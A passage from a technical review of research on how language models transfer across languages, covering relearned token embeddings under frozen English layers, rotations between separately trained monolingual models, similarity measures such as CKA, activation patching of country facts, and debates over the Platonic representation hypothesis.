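Artetxe and colleagues compared this method with two others. One was joint training on English and a second language with separate vocabularies. The other used mapped word vectors. They trained skip-gram vectors for each language, rotated the non-English vectors onto the English ones, and trained an English BERT on top of the frozen English vectors. To test another language, they replaced the English vectors with that language's rotated vectors.

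They also tried three additions to the basic method. The first gives the second language its own position vectors, so it need not follow English word order. The second adds random noise to the English vectors during fine-tuning, which makes the layers less sensitive to a change of vectors. The third inserts adapters, which are small trainable layers, between the frozen layers in step 2. In the table, each addition is combined with those above it. XNLI scores are percentage accuracy, and XQuAD is a question-answering test scored from 0 to 100.

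| Method | XNLI, average | XNLI, Chinese | XQuAD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped word vectors (best version on XNLI) | 60.1 | 60.2 | 39.5 |
| English layers, new token vectors | 67.8 | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| With new position vectors | 69.1 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| With noise | 70.0 | 70.6 | 57.8 |
| With adapters | 69.5 | 70.3 | 66.8 |
| Joint training on two languages | 71.1 | 72.5 | 67.0 |

On XNLI, layers trained only on English score about three points below joint training in the basic version and about one point below in the best. These average scores include English, but leaving it out lowers both top methods' averages by just under a point, so the gap between them stays the same. Most figures come from a single run, so a one-point difference means little.

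The gap between relearned and mapped vectors is much larger, especially for languages far from English. In Swahili, mapped vectors scored 34.8%, about the same as guessing, while relearned vectors with noise scored 62.5%. In Turkish, the figures were 55.0% and 68.1%. Mapped vectors did best only at sorting news articles into four broad subjects, a task that Artetxe and colleagues think a model can do from a few keywords.

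For Greek, Thai and Swahili, step 2 sometimes failed to reach a good solution when the model also had to learn position vectors. The researchers ran it three times for each of these languages and kept the version that did best on XNLI's development set. English scores don't depend on the new vectors, so the researchers presumably used labelled examples in each language to choose the best version, which would mean these three results aren't strictly zero-shot.

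### XQuAD

Artetxe and colleagues suspected that models could use the word clues in XNLI to solve much of it without deeper understanding, so they built a harder test, XQuAD. It contains 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD, an English question-answering dataset, with professional translations into ten other languages. The model must mark the words in a paragraph that answer a question. For example, given a paragraph about steam engines and a question about their usual source of heat, it should mark "burning combustible materials". The score measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

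The basic method averaged 61.1, about six points below joint training. Adding adapters raised the average almost to the level of joint training, but adapters learn from text in the second language, so that score doesn't measure what the English layers can do alone.

On this test, Turkish and Hindi scored only 16.2 and 19.3 with their own position vectors, while the other nine languages averaged 65.5. Yet with the same vectors, Turkish reached 66.0% and Hindi 61.1% on XNLI. A respectable XNLI score therefore doesn't guarantee that the English layers can process the new language well enough to find an answer in a paragraph.

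### Tests of meaning and grammar

Artetxe and colleagues also wanted to find out what kind of knowledge carries over. Suitable tests existed only in English, so they reversed the direction, training models on ten other languages and then giving each one English token vectors. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, these models did about as well as one trained on English. So the method doesn't depend on a special property of English.

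Grammar seemed to transfer less well. In one test, the model chose between two sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject. The original English model was right 86.5% of the time, while the models from other languages averaged 63%, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers concluded that grammatical abstractions are harder to transfer than abstractions of meaning.

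A control experiment in the same paper makes this conclusion doubtful. When the researchers froze an English model and relearned its English vectors, accuracy on the same test fell to 58.2%, lower than for most of the other languages. Most of the loss must therefore come from relearning the vectors through frozen layers, whatever the language. The frozen layers may hold more transferable grammar than these scores suggest.

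### Fitting a language to English coordinates

Step 2 looks for the token vectors $E$ that make the second language's masked words most predictable:

$$\min_E\ -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{masked}}\log p\,(w_t\mid \text{context};\,E,\theta_{\text{English}})$$

The layer weights, $\theta_{\text{English}}$, stay fixed, so they can't compensate for a rotation of the token vectors. Training therefore has to move the second language's vectors into English coordinates.

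Step 2 can also change the shape formed by the Chinese vectors. With 768 numbers for each of 32,000 word pieces, it adjusts about 24.6 million numbers, whereas a rotation in 768 dimensions has only about 295,000 degrees of freedom. Even if the Chinese vectors would have taken a different shape on their own, training through the English layers could rearrange them individually. The experiment shows that the structure learned from English is usable for Chinese, but not that a model trained on Chinese alone would develop the same structure.

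The mapped word vectors are a more direct test of whether the second language's embedding space has the same shape as the English one, because rotation doesn't change the shape. Their lower scores suggest that the shapes match only partly. But these scores probably understate the match, because the vectors are static and, for languages with a small Wikipedia, of poor quality.

de Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, checked directly where the new vectors end up. They froze the layers of the small version of GPT-2, an English next-word model, and relearned its token vectors for Italian and Dutch. They then took 200 random English tokens and looked up the nearest token in each new language. By their own judgement, it was a correct translation for 85% of the tokens in Italian and 89% in Dutch, although they had used no dictionary and fitted no map. The model could also put Italian adjectives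 after their nouns, but it sometimes used English word order in Dutch.

They also tried to move the new vectors into a larger GPT-2, using a map fitted on the 50,000 English tokens that both models share. A Procrustes map preserved 61% of each token's 1,000 nearest English neighbours, compared with 56% for a least-squares map. But the Italian model's perplexity was about 8 trillion with the Procrustes map and 364 with least squares, so preserving neighbours was not enough for the frozen layers to predict well. One likely reason is that the Procrustes map is a rotation, which can't change the vectors' lengths to match the larger model's scale.

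English coordinates also influence the later layers. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) added adapters for new languages to a frozen model and tracked its predictions layer by layer. The predictions developed mostly in the model's original language, and the new language became prominent only in the last few layers. The adapters largely preserved the structure of the model's existing space.

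### Layers trained on music, code or nothing

Even if English layers work for Chinese, what they contribute might have little to do with language. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), training only the input and output vectors was enough for transformers with random, frozen layers to solve four algorithmic tasks perfectly. Good results with frozen layers therefore need a comparison with untrained layers, which Artetxe and colleagues did not include.

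In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) made this comparison with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. They trained the networks on different kinds of data, froze them, and then learned Spanish word vectors for each. The vocabularies never overlapped. The table gives perplexity on Spanish text, where lower is better.

| Training data for the frozen layers | Perplexity in Spanish |
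|---|---|
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 171 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| Japanese | 108 |
| English | 85 |
| Italian | 67 |
| Spanish | 52 |

New word vectors alone do little, since the networks trained on random words predict Spanish very badly. Training on music instead halves the perplexity, so some of the benefit comes from structure that isn't linguistic. But every human language did better than music or code, and among Indo-European languages the perplexity rose almost in proportion to the number of grammatical differences from Spanish. The frozen layers therefore seem to have learned general sequence processing, something common to human languages, and some features of particular grammars.

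Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, ran similar experiments with small transformers as well as LSTMs, this time with English as the second language. Layers trained on English, Spanish or Japanese predicted English about equally well, and better than layers trained on any of their artificial languages. They suggest that part of what transfers is a way of representing each word using the words at particular positions around it, which would be useful in any language. This is a much weaker claim than that the layers contain shared concepts. Their models had only three layers, so larger models may transfer more.

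### New vocabularies for large language models

Developers now relearn token vectors mainly to add languages to large next-word models. These models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, often break words in other scripts into many fragments. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2's tokenizer uses 12 times as many tokens for a Burmese text as for its English equivalent. Developers can replace the vocabulary or add to it. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), they tend to prefer replacement when the model has to work only in the new language.

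Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the closest successor to the 2019 method in *Tokenizer-Aware Cross-Lingual Adaptation of Decoder-Only LLMs through Embedding Relearning and Swapping*. They applied it to Google's Gemma 2 models, using a separate new vocabulary for each of three language groups (South-East Asian, African and Indic). They trained the new vectors on 200 billion tokens with the layers frozen, separately fine-tuned the layers on English instructions, and then combined the new vectors with the fine-tuned layers.

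The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a reading test rose from 70.6% to 78.1% in the South-East Asian languages, from 49.9% to 57.5% in the African languages and from 68.9% to 71.2% in the Indic languages. Its average score on a set of English tasks fell only slightly, from 83.5 to 82.3.

Writing in the new languages was less reliable. With the largest model, the score for translating from English into Indic languages fell from 29.6 to 23.9. Jiang and colleagues attribute such losses partly to errors that build up as the model generates tokens. Briefly training a small number of weights added to the layers raised the score to 40.6.

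These results are weaker evidence about English than those of the original experiment, because Gemma 2 already knew other languages to some degree, the training text included translated sentence pairs, and the new vectors started from the old ones. But they show that the method still works with much larger models and with languages that have little text.

Another company's results suggest how much frozen layers limit performance in a new language. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) roughly doubled the vocabulary of a multilingual model from Liquid AI in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*. They first trained only the new token vectors, on 600 billion tokens, and then all the weights, on another 400 billion. The table gives accuracy on a general-knowledge test with four answer choices per question.

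| Language | Original model | New vocabulary, untrained | New vectors trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |
| Indonesian | 41.9 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 51.0 |

Training the vectors mostly repaired the damage from changing the vocabulary, and the large gains came once the layers were trained too. Some of those gains may be due to the additional training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a shorter version of the first stage, with about 3 billion tokens.

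When Soegeng and colleagues add a word to the vocabulary, they make the first 87.5% of the numbers in its vector identical to those of its English translation. The rest start out equal but can change during training, as can the model's layers. With this method, the share of XQuAD answers that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 matched exactly rose to 44.96%, from 30.65% with the original vocabulary. The best of the other methods for adding words, given the same training text, reached 38.36%. Translation into the new languages did not improve, so sharing coordinates with English seems to have helped the model understand them more than write them.

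## Transformers trained separately on one language each

Training a separate transformer on each language shows what structure that language produces without the English layers that Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama used. The models share no parameters, so any similarity in the shape of their embedding spaces must come from the texts, the architecture or the training task. Researchers can measure this similarity directly, or fit a rotation on known translations and test whether one model's vectors then work inside the other.

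### Rotating one BERT onto another

Besides their bilingual models, Wu and colleagues trained separate eight-layer BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. They then centred the vectors, scaled them to equal length, and computed the Procrustes solution between pairs of models.

The first tests were on single words. The vectors in the embedding layers aligned slightly better across languages than fastText vectors for the same vocabulary. For the higher layers, each word's vectors were averaged over 500,000 sentences. These averages gave worse translations than fastText did, though the translations improved towards the top of the network.

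For whole sentences, they fitted the rotation on 10,000 parallel sentences from XNLI and then searched for translations in a different collection. Retrieval worked best at the lower layers. They called the accuracy surprisingly good for so few sentence pairs, and noted that Artetxe and Schwenk's encoder, trained on millions of pairs, exceeds 95%.

They also tested transfer, using the tasks of parsing and recognising names:

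1. Take the first few layers of the English model and freeze them. Add four new transformer layers and a task layer on top, and train these on labelled English sentences.
2. Run a Chinese sentence through the same number of layers of the Chinese model.
3. Rotate the resulting vectors into the English model's coordinates. The rotation comes from pairs of corresponding words, which alignment software found in the 10,000 parallel sentences.
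4. Pass the rotated vectors to the layers trained on English, without further training.

The researchers rotated the Chinese points and left the English classifier unchanged, as in the example of *dog*, *cat* and *car*, but on a realistic scale. Transfer worked fairly well, and best when they joined the models at a middle layer. It was usually worse than with a bilingual model, except for parsing in French.

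The shortfall was larger for names than for parsing. Wu and colleagues suggest that a simple map can align information about syntax more easily than information about particular people and places. A single linear map between static word vectors also did worst near names, which fits this explanation. But parsing scores had less room to fall in Chinese, where even the ordinary bilingual model scored only 28.8 out of 100.

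CKA ignores rotation, so its scores for the same models compare the shapes of the embedding spaces regardless of their coordinates. Bilingual models scored only slightly higher than pairs of monolingual ones, and both scored well above a comparison with untrained networks. Joint training raised the score less for English and Chinese than for English and French. These results suggest that joint training changes the shapes only a little and mainly gives the two languages common coordinates.

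### The Goldfish models

Wu and colleagues studied five languages and one type of model. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) released a much larger collection of 1,154 small next-word models covering 350 languages. They trained each model from scratch on a single language, with its own tokenizer.

The models are trained on matched amounts of text, equivalent to 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of English. The number of bytes varies by language because scripts differ in how many they need. Khmer takes 3.91 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so a Khmer model is trained on 3.91 times as many. The largest amount corresponds to about 200 million English tokens, and training makes ten passes over it. The largest models have 125 million parameters.

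These models are weak by current standards. On a test of grammatical agreement, they averaged 78.8%, where guessing gives 50%, and beat several larger multilingual models. On a reading test with four possible answers, they averaged 28.2%, barely above the 25% that guessing gives. Any similarity between their embedding spaces therefore doesn't depend on an ability to reason.

Zhou and colleagues compared the Goldfish models for English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, which form 36 pairs. They ran each model on the same sentences in its own language and computed CKA between the models' representations, with shuffled translations as a control. The table gives average scores at the last layer on FLORES, a collection of professionally translated sentences that Chang and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

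| What the vectors represent | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, all tokens weighted equally | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Sentences, later tokens weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Single words paired with their translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Shuffling changes only which sentences are paired, so the difference between the columns must come from matching sentences by meaning. An effect of architecture alone would raise both columns, though CKA's other weaknesses remain. The lower score for words suggests that the models agree more on what a sentence is about than on the details of each word.

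The scores are not reliable to two decimal places. Averaging the scores for the 36 pairs in the paper's appendix gives about 0.80 for translations and 0.24 for shuffled sentences, compared with 0.78 and 0.17 under what should be the same conditions. The scores also depend on the choice of sentences. English and Hindi scored 0.79 on FLORES but 0.34 on OPUS, another collection of translations. On Tatoeba, Spanish and Hindi scored 0.65 even with the sentences shuffled, so comparing that score with the one for translations reveals little.

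### Grammar and the amount of text

Pairs of languages with similar grammar tended to have higher CKA scores. Zhou and colleagues took a measure of syntactic distance from a database of language features and found that its rank correlation with CKA was −0.64. The correlation was −0.37 for distance in the family tree and −0.44 for geographic distance, while differences in speech sounds had no significant relation to CKA. These measures overlap, because related languages tend to be close together and share grammar, and the researchers didn't try to separate them. The 36 pairs also reuse the same nine models, so they provide fewer than 36 independent observations.

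The size of the effect is unclear. The main text reports a score of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, but the appendix reports 0.85 and 0.77 for the same pairs. In both, the most distant languages score far above the shuffled control.

CKA scores rose with each increase in text, from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Between 10 and 100 megabytes, the model also grew from 39 million to 125 million parameters, so part of that rise may be due to model size. The other steps changed only the amount of text. Pairs of models that predicted their own languages better also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between prediction error and CKA. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard had found a similar pattern in static word vectors, where even two sets of English vectors matched poorly if they had too little training.

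The pattern extends to languages with fewer resources. Zhou and colleagues compared English with Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic and found middle-layer scores between 0.80 and 0.84. The shuffled control was about 0.25 for the first three but 0.41 for Amharic, so Amharic's score of 0.81 is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Five larger models

All Goldfish models have the same design, which could make them resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with five models of roughly a billion parameters from different research groups: Pythia for English, Zh-Pythia for Chinese, Tucano for Portuguese, Bielik for Polish and Minerva for Italian. The ten pairs of models averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

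Two of the five models that Zhou and colleagues describe as monolingual are not. Orlando, Moroni and colleagues (2024) report in *Minerva LLMs* that they trained the billion-parameter "Italian" model on 100 billion tokens each of Italian and English. They also trained its tokenizer on a balanced mixture of the two languages.

In *Bielik v3 Small*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) adapted Bielik from Qwen2.5, a multilingual model, by replacing the vocabulary and continuing the training. Of the 292 billion tokens they used, 237 billion came from their Polish corpus, and they added English text so that the model wouldn't lose what it had already learned.

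The Chinese model is a better test. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) trained it from scratch on 3 billion tokens from more than 7,000 Chinese books. The model has the same architecture as the English Pythia, though, so that pair is less independent than the others.

Leaving out Minerva and Bielik doesn't weaken the result. The remaining three pairs score 0.84 for English and Portuguese, 0.70 for English and Chinese, and 0.69 for Chinese and Portuguese, an average of 0.74. Bielik has the lowest scores of the five models, between 0.61 and 0.67, even though it descends from a multilingual model. The larger models therefore support the Goldfish result, but with only three usable pairs instead of ten.

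### Foreign text in monolingual corpora

A model trained on one language may have seen others by accident. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, searched six English training corpora with a program that identifies languages. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages, less than 1% of its text. They read samples of the lines containing other languages and found that some paired English text with its translation.

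Even small shares of foreign text in the training data seem to matter. For RoBERTa, an English model similar to BERT, the share was 0.78%. The more text the data contained in a language, the better RoBERTa's vectors worked for labelling parts of speech in that language, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger. A language's similarity to English was a weaker predictor. Blevins and Zettlemoyer didn't retrain the models on text with the other languages removed, so they showed a correlation but didn't measure the effect of the foreign text. They argue, however, that no model trained on a large scale is truly monolingual.

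Zhou and colleagues checked the Goldfish corpora by classifying the language of 5,000 lines from each. In the eight non-English corpora of the main comparison, at most 0.1% of the lines were English. For a model trained on 1,000 megabytes, that is at most about one megabyte of English, a fifth of the training data of the smallest Goldfish models. A model seems unlikely to learn enough English from this to produce the scores above.

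The check can miss foreign text, such as an English phrase inside a French sentence, because the program labels whole lines. In the Hindi corpus, 0.82% of lines were in another language. The corpora for the four less-resourced languages are noisier, with 1.54% English in the Swahili one. Chang and colleagues likewise say they can't guarantee that their models are free of other languages. Foreign text could therefore add a little to the similarity, particularly for Swahili, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

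### A rotation against more flexible maps

CKA doesn't supply a map from one space to the other, so Zhou and colleagues fitted three kinds of map between the Goldfish models: the Procrustes rotation, an affine map (any matrix followed by a constant shift), and a small neural network with one hidden layer. They used about 4,000 parallel sentences for each pair of languages and kept about 1,000 for testing. The table gives results for the final layer, averaged over all pairs.

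| Map | Precision at 1, test sentences only | Precision at 1, all sentences as candidates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

Without a map between the models' embedding spaces, retrieval accuracy is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 sentences. The models therefore do not share a coordinate system, and any foreign text in their training data did not give them one. A single rotation is enough to find the right translation for nearly nine sentences in ten.

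The rotation retrieves best, although it is the most restricted of the three maps. All three methods minimise squared error, and every rotation is also an affine map, so the affine map should fit at least as well. It does so even on sentences it hasn't seen, so ordinary overfitting can't explain its poorer retrieval. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reason is the difference between squared error and the cosine, which is used for retrieval and depends only on a vector's direction. A rotation keeps all the angles between the source vectors, while the other maps can distort them to reduce the squared error.

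A simplified calculation shows why distortion pays. Suppose that a rotation has already matched up the coordinates of the two models. Let $x$ be one coordinate of a source sentence and $y$ the same coordinate of its translation, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The rotation leaves $x$ as it is, while an affine map can multiply it by a factor $a$:

$$E(x-y)^2=2-2\rho,\qquad \min_a E(ax-y)^2=1-\rho^2\ \text{ at } a=\rho$$

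The difference between the two errors is $(1-\rho)^2$, so shrinking a coordinate always reduces the error, especially where the languages agree least. The affine map shrinks a coordinate with $\rho=0.9$ by a tenth and one with $\rho=0.3$ by seven tenths, which turns the vector towards the coordinates that are easy to predict. If it shrank every coordinate equally, the angles would not change.

For example, a sentence might lie at (1, 2), its translation at (1, 1.2), and an unrelated sentence at (1, 0.5). The rotation leaves the first vector at (1, 2), where its squared error is 0.64 and it is 13 degrees from the translation and 37 from the unrelated sentence. The affine map moves it to (0.9, 0.6) and cuts the error to 0.37, but the vector is now 17 degrees from the translation and only 7 from the unrelated sentence, so the affine map retrieves the wrong sentence.

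The rotation is still far from a perfect fit. Zhou and colleagues examined the remaining error at layer 8 for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and found it was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. Between 68% and 73% of the error lay outside the 50 directions in which the target vectors vary most. So the models' spaces match in their broad layout, but much less in finer distinctions. Hoshen and Wolf's earlier dictionary-free method for word vectors similarly succeeded with 50 main directions but failed with all 300.

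Zhou and colleagues infer that the remaining error matters little in practice because the model makes little use of those directions. They didn't test this, and a direction with little variation overall could still distinguish two people or two cities.

### Disagreement about the layers

The best layer for matching two languages differs from study to study. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared separate English, French and Chinese BERT models on about 1,650 sentences from an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They fitted a rotation on half of the sentences and measured the correlation between the rotated vectors and the target vectors on the rest. The correlation exceeded that of untrained models by 0.054 at the first layer, 0.154 at a layer somewhat above the middle and 0.116 at the last layer.

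These correlations are modest, perhaps partly because 825 sentences is a small sample for fitting a rotation in hundreds of dimensions. They also measure agreement coordinate by coordinate, which is a harder test than finding the nearest sentence.

| Study | Test | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Retrieving sentences after a rotation | Lower |
| Wu and colleagues | Parsing and name recognition through a rotation | Middle |
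| Wu and colleagues | Translating averaged word vectors | Higher |
| Zada and colleagues | Correlation after a rotation | Above the middle |
| Zhou and colleagues | Retrieving sentences after a rotation | Middle (6 to 8 of 12) |
| Zhou and colleagues | CKA between Goldfish models | Nearly the same throughout |
| Zhou and colleagues | CKA between Goldfish and Pythia in one language | First and last |

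Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, since Wu and colleagues got three different results from the same models. The type of model may matter too. Retrieval peaked in the lower layers of their masked models but in the middle of the Goldfish models, which predict the next word. When retrieval peaked, the rotation found 98.1% of French translations at layer 8 and 98.7% of Russian ones at layer 6, with all sentences as candidates.

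The comparison between Goldfish and Pythia is a reason not to read too much into any of these profiles. Both models had learned the same language, yet they were least alike in the middle layers, where many researchers expect to find meaning that doesn't depend on the language. Two designs can apparently process the same language somewhat differently between input and output.

### Moving a country from one model to another

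Two spaces can match well enough for retrieval without the models using their vectors in the same way. To test for use, Zhou and colleagues turned to activation patching, which replaces a model's internal vector with another during a run to see how the output changes. They moved vectors from the English Goldfish model into the German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese ones. With German as the target, a single test goes like this:

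1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and save the vector for *France* at every layer.
2. Rotate each saved vector with the Procrustes solution for its layer.
3. Run the German model on the German version of the sentence, but about another country, say Japan.
4. From a chosen layer up to the last, replace the vector for *Japan* with the rotated vector for *France*.
5. Check whether *Paris* has become more probable as the next word than it was without the replacement.

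France is the donor in this example. The 30 countries give 870 combinations of a donor and a different country in the prompt. The researchers changed the vector at the country's name rather than at the end of the sentence, so the German model still had to carry the information forward and find the capital itself. They took the rotations from the earlier experiment with parallel sentences and did not adjust them for this task.

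| Vector inserted into the target model | Success rate across the five languages |
|---|---|
| The target model's own vector for the donor country | 76–98% |
| English vector, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random vector with the same mean and covariance as the English ones | About 50% |
| English vector, not rotated | Below 50% |

The target model's own vector sets a rough upper limit, since a vector mapped from English shouldn't do much better. In German, the model's own vector reached 98% and the rotated English vector reached 85%. Without rotation, the English vector did worse than a random one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the unrotated vector is a clear signal for something else in the German model, just as the unrotated German points were under the English rule for "animal".

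Zhou and colleagues counted a patch as a success if it made the donor's capital more probable. A rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts, even if *Tokyo* remains the model's answer. The success rates are therefore weaker evidence than they sound when the patch is described, as it is in the paper, as flipping the prediction to the donor's capital. The researchers also scored only the first token of each answer.

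The choice of layers also raises the figures. For each target language, the researchers tried eight starting layers and reported the one that gave the best results on the same 870 combinations. When they fixed the start at layer 2, the German rate was 79.7% instead of 85%.

The replacement could also succeed if the rotated vector gave the German model only the information that the sentence is about some country, without indicating which. Replacing *Japan* with it would then make *Tokyo* less likely and many other capitals, including *Paris*, more likely. The random vectors don't rule this out, because they needn't resemble a country at all. A better control would check whether *Paris* gains more than *Madrid* or *Cairo*. When Zhou and colleagues tested the affine map, they compared the donor country's capital with the prompt country's. The map often raised the prompt country's capital more,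 so they dropped the map from the main results.

They extended the test to six other kinds of fact, but only between English and German and always starting at layer 2. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Fact | Combinations | German model's own vector | Rotated English vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| Country of a city | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
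| Continent of a country | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| City of a landmark | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Author of a work | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

The random vectors' success rates range from 5% to 64%, so 50% is only nominally the chance level, and the useful comparison is between the last two columns. For continents, the rotated vector succeeds in just over half the cases, but that is ten times the rate of the random one. The rotated vector does better than the random one for all seven kinds of fact, although the margin for composers could be due to chance. It also does better than the German model's own vector for composers and inventors, but this probably means little because there are so few combinations.

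Together, the results make it likely that the rotation carries some usable information from one model to the other. It is still unclear how specific that information is and whether it would often change the German model's answer.

*The Same But Different* (2024) gives further evidence that separately trained models compute in similar ways. It compared how English GPT-2 and a Chinese model of the same architecture complete a sentence with the right one of two names mentioned earlier. The researchers traced which parts of each network produced the answer and found largely the same sequence of steps in both, although each model also had a type of component that the other lacked. Similar steps would help explain why a rotated vector is useful in its new model. However, the comparison covers only one simple task, and the shared architecture may have made a common solution more likely.

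### The need for parallel sentences

All the rotations in these experiments depend on translations. A few thousand sentence pairs are few compared with the training text, but even that many are hard to obtain for many languages. Zhou and colleagues didn't try to find the rotation without translations, as Conneau, Lample and colleagues had done for word vectors. They also didn't fit rotations for Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek or Amharic, and measured only CKA for those languages. Eight of the nine languages in their main comparison have abundant text, and text in the ninth, Hindi, is not scarce.

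They also tested models only up to about a billion parameters, because most larger models described as monolingual have seen a measurable amount of other languages. They expect the match to improve in larger models, as it did with more text, but a clean test would require training such models on carefully filtered corpora.

If a modest number of translations is enough, developers could train a separate model for each language and connect the models afterwards. In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and colleagues joined two Goldfish models into a working bilingual system that came close to a jointly trained one. They leave a systematic study to later work.

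## Whether similarity scores show convergence or an artefact of measurement

The resemblance between separately trained language models is one case of a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks trained on different data, tasks and even media approach the same statistical model of the world as they improve. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, an English sentence, its German translation and a photograph are shadows of the same event, so good models of each should arrange them similarly.

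Several groups have since argued that part of the evidence is an artefact of how researchers score similarity. Most of their objections concern images and text, but the experiments on languages use the same scores.

### The original evidence and the reasons offered for it

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled each other, while weak models varied more. They then ran language models on 1,024 Wikipedia captions and vision models on the matching images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the shortfall was noise or real disagreement.

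Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations serve many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to find it. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The second reason is compatible with the idea of Wu and colleagues that limited capacity makes a bilingual model overlay its languages, although the two seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues were explaining shared coordinates inside one model, while Huh and colleagues were explaining a shared shape across separate models.

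A mathematical argument also supports convergence, in an idealised world where every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Some models learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In the best possible model of this kind, the dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the same log ratio of co-occurrence that shapes simple word vectors. That ratio depends only on how often events occur together, not on whether they are photographed or described, so the vectors learned from images and from text would have the same shape up to a rotation.

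Captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues accept that this missing information limits how closely text and image representations can match. Translations come much closer to a one-to-one correspondence, so the convergence hypothesis is more likely to hold between languages than between text and images.

### Translating between models without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, provided the strongest constructive support for convergence by building vec2vec, which translates one text-embedding model's vectors into another's. A text-embedding model represents a whole passage as a single vector. During training, vec2vec never receives both models' vectors for the same passage.

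Each model has its own input network $A$ and output network $B$, and all vectors pass through a shared network $T$ in between. A vector $x$ from the first model reaches the second model's space as

$$F_1(x)=B_2(T(A_1(x)))$$

As in the dictionary-free method for word vectors, discriminators try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones. This alone isn't enough, because a map could send passages about cooking to the region for sport and still produce vectors that look genuine. Jha and colleagues therefore added three penalties:

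- A vector that passes through $T$ and returns to its own space should come back unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back, which they enforce by minimising $\lVert F_2(F_1(x))-x\rVert^2$.
- The dot products between vectors should stay about the same after translation. This is where the assumption of a shared shape comes in.

The vec2vec experiments used a million training passages for each model, with no overlap between the two sets. Between models built on different base networks, vec2vec ranked the correct vector first among 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, with an average of 95%. Without translation, the figure was zero. Three of the five main models share the base network BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs don't test the method.

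Training is fragile. For one pair of models, removing any one of the tested components cut accuracy from 91% to zero, and the researchers kept the best of several training runs. Accuracy also depended on the subject matter. On medical records, it ranged from 1% to 60% between different base networks, although the average cosine similarity with the correct vector stayed above 0.65. With CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, accuracy ranged from zero to 72%.

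Jha and colleagues did not test vec2vec across languages. Their text collections are all in English, and the method assumes the user knows which language the hidden text is in. Both training sets also came from the same source, questions with answers from Wikipedia. The dictionary-free method for word vectors failed when two languages' texts covered different subjects, so vec2vec's success within one English collection is limited evidence about English and German. That success is good evidence that different models of English have distinctively similar shapes, since an inflated similarity score would not enable the method to pick the right passage out of thousands.

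### How width and depth inflate scores

Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA rises with a network's width, the number of values in each vector, even when two sets of vectors are unrelated. For example, if three sentences are each given a random vector of 10,000 numbers, the vectors are almost perpendicular, so the three points form a nearly equilateral triangle. A second set of random vectors forms another such triangle. The two triangles match however the sentences are paired, so CKA is close to 1.

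For $n$ items with independent random vectors of $d$ numbers, spread evenly in all directions, the numerator of CKA averages about $nd^2$ and the denominator about $nd(n+d)$. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

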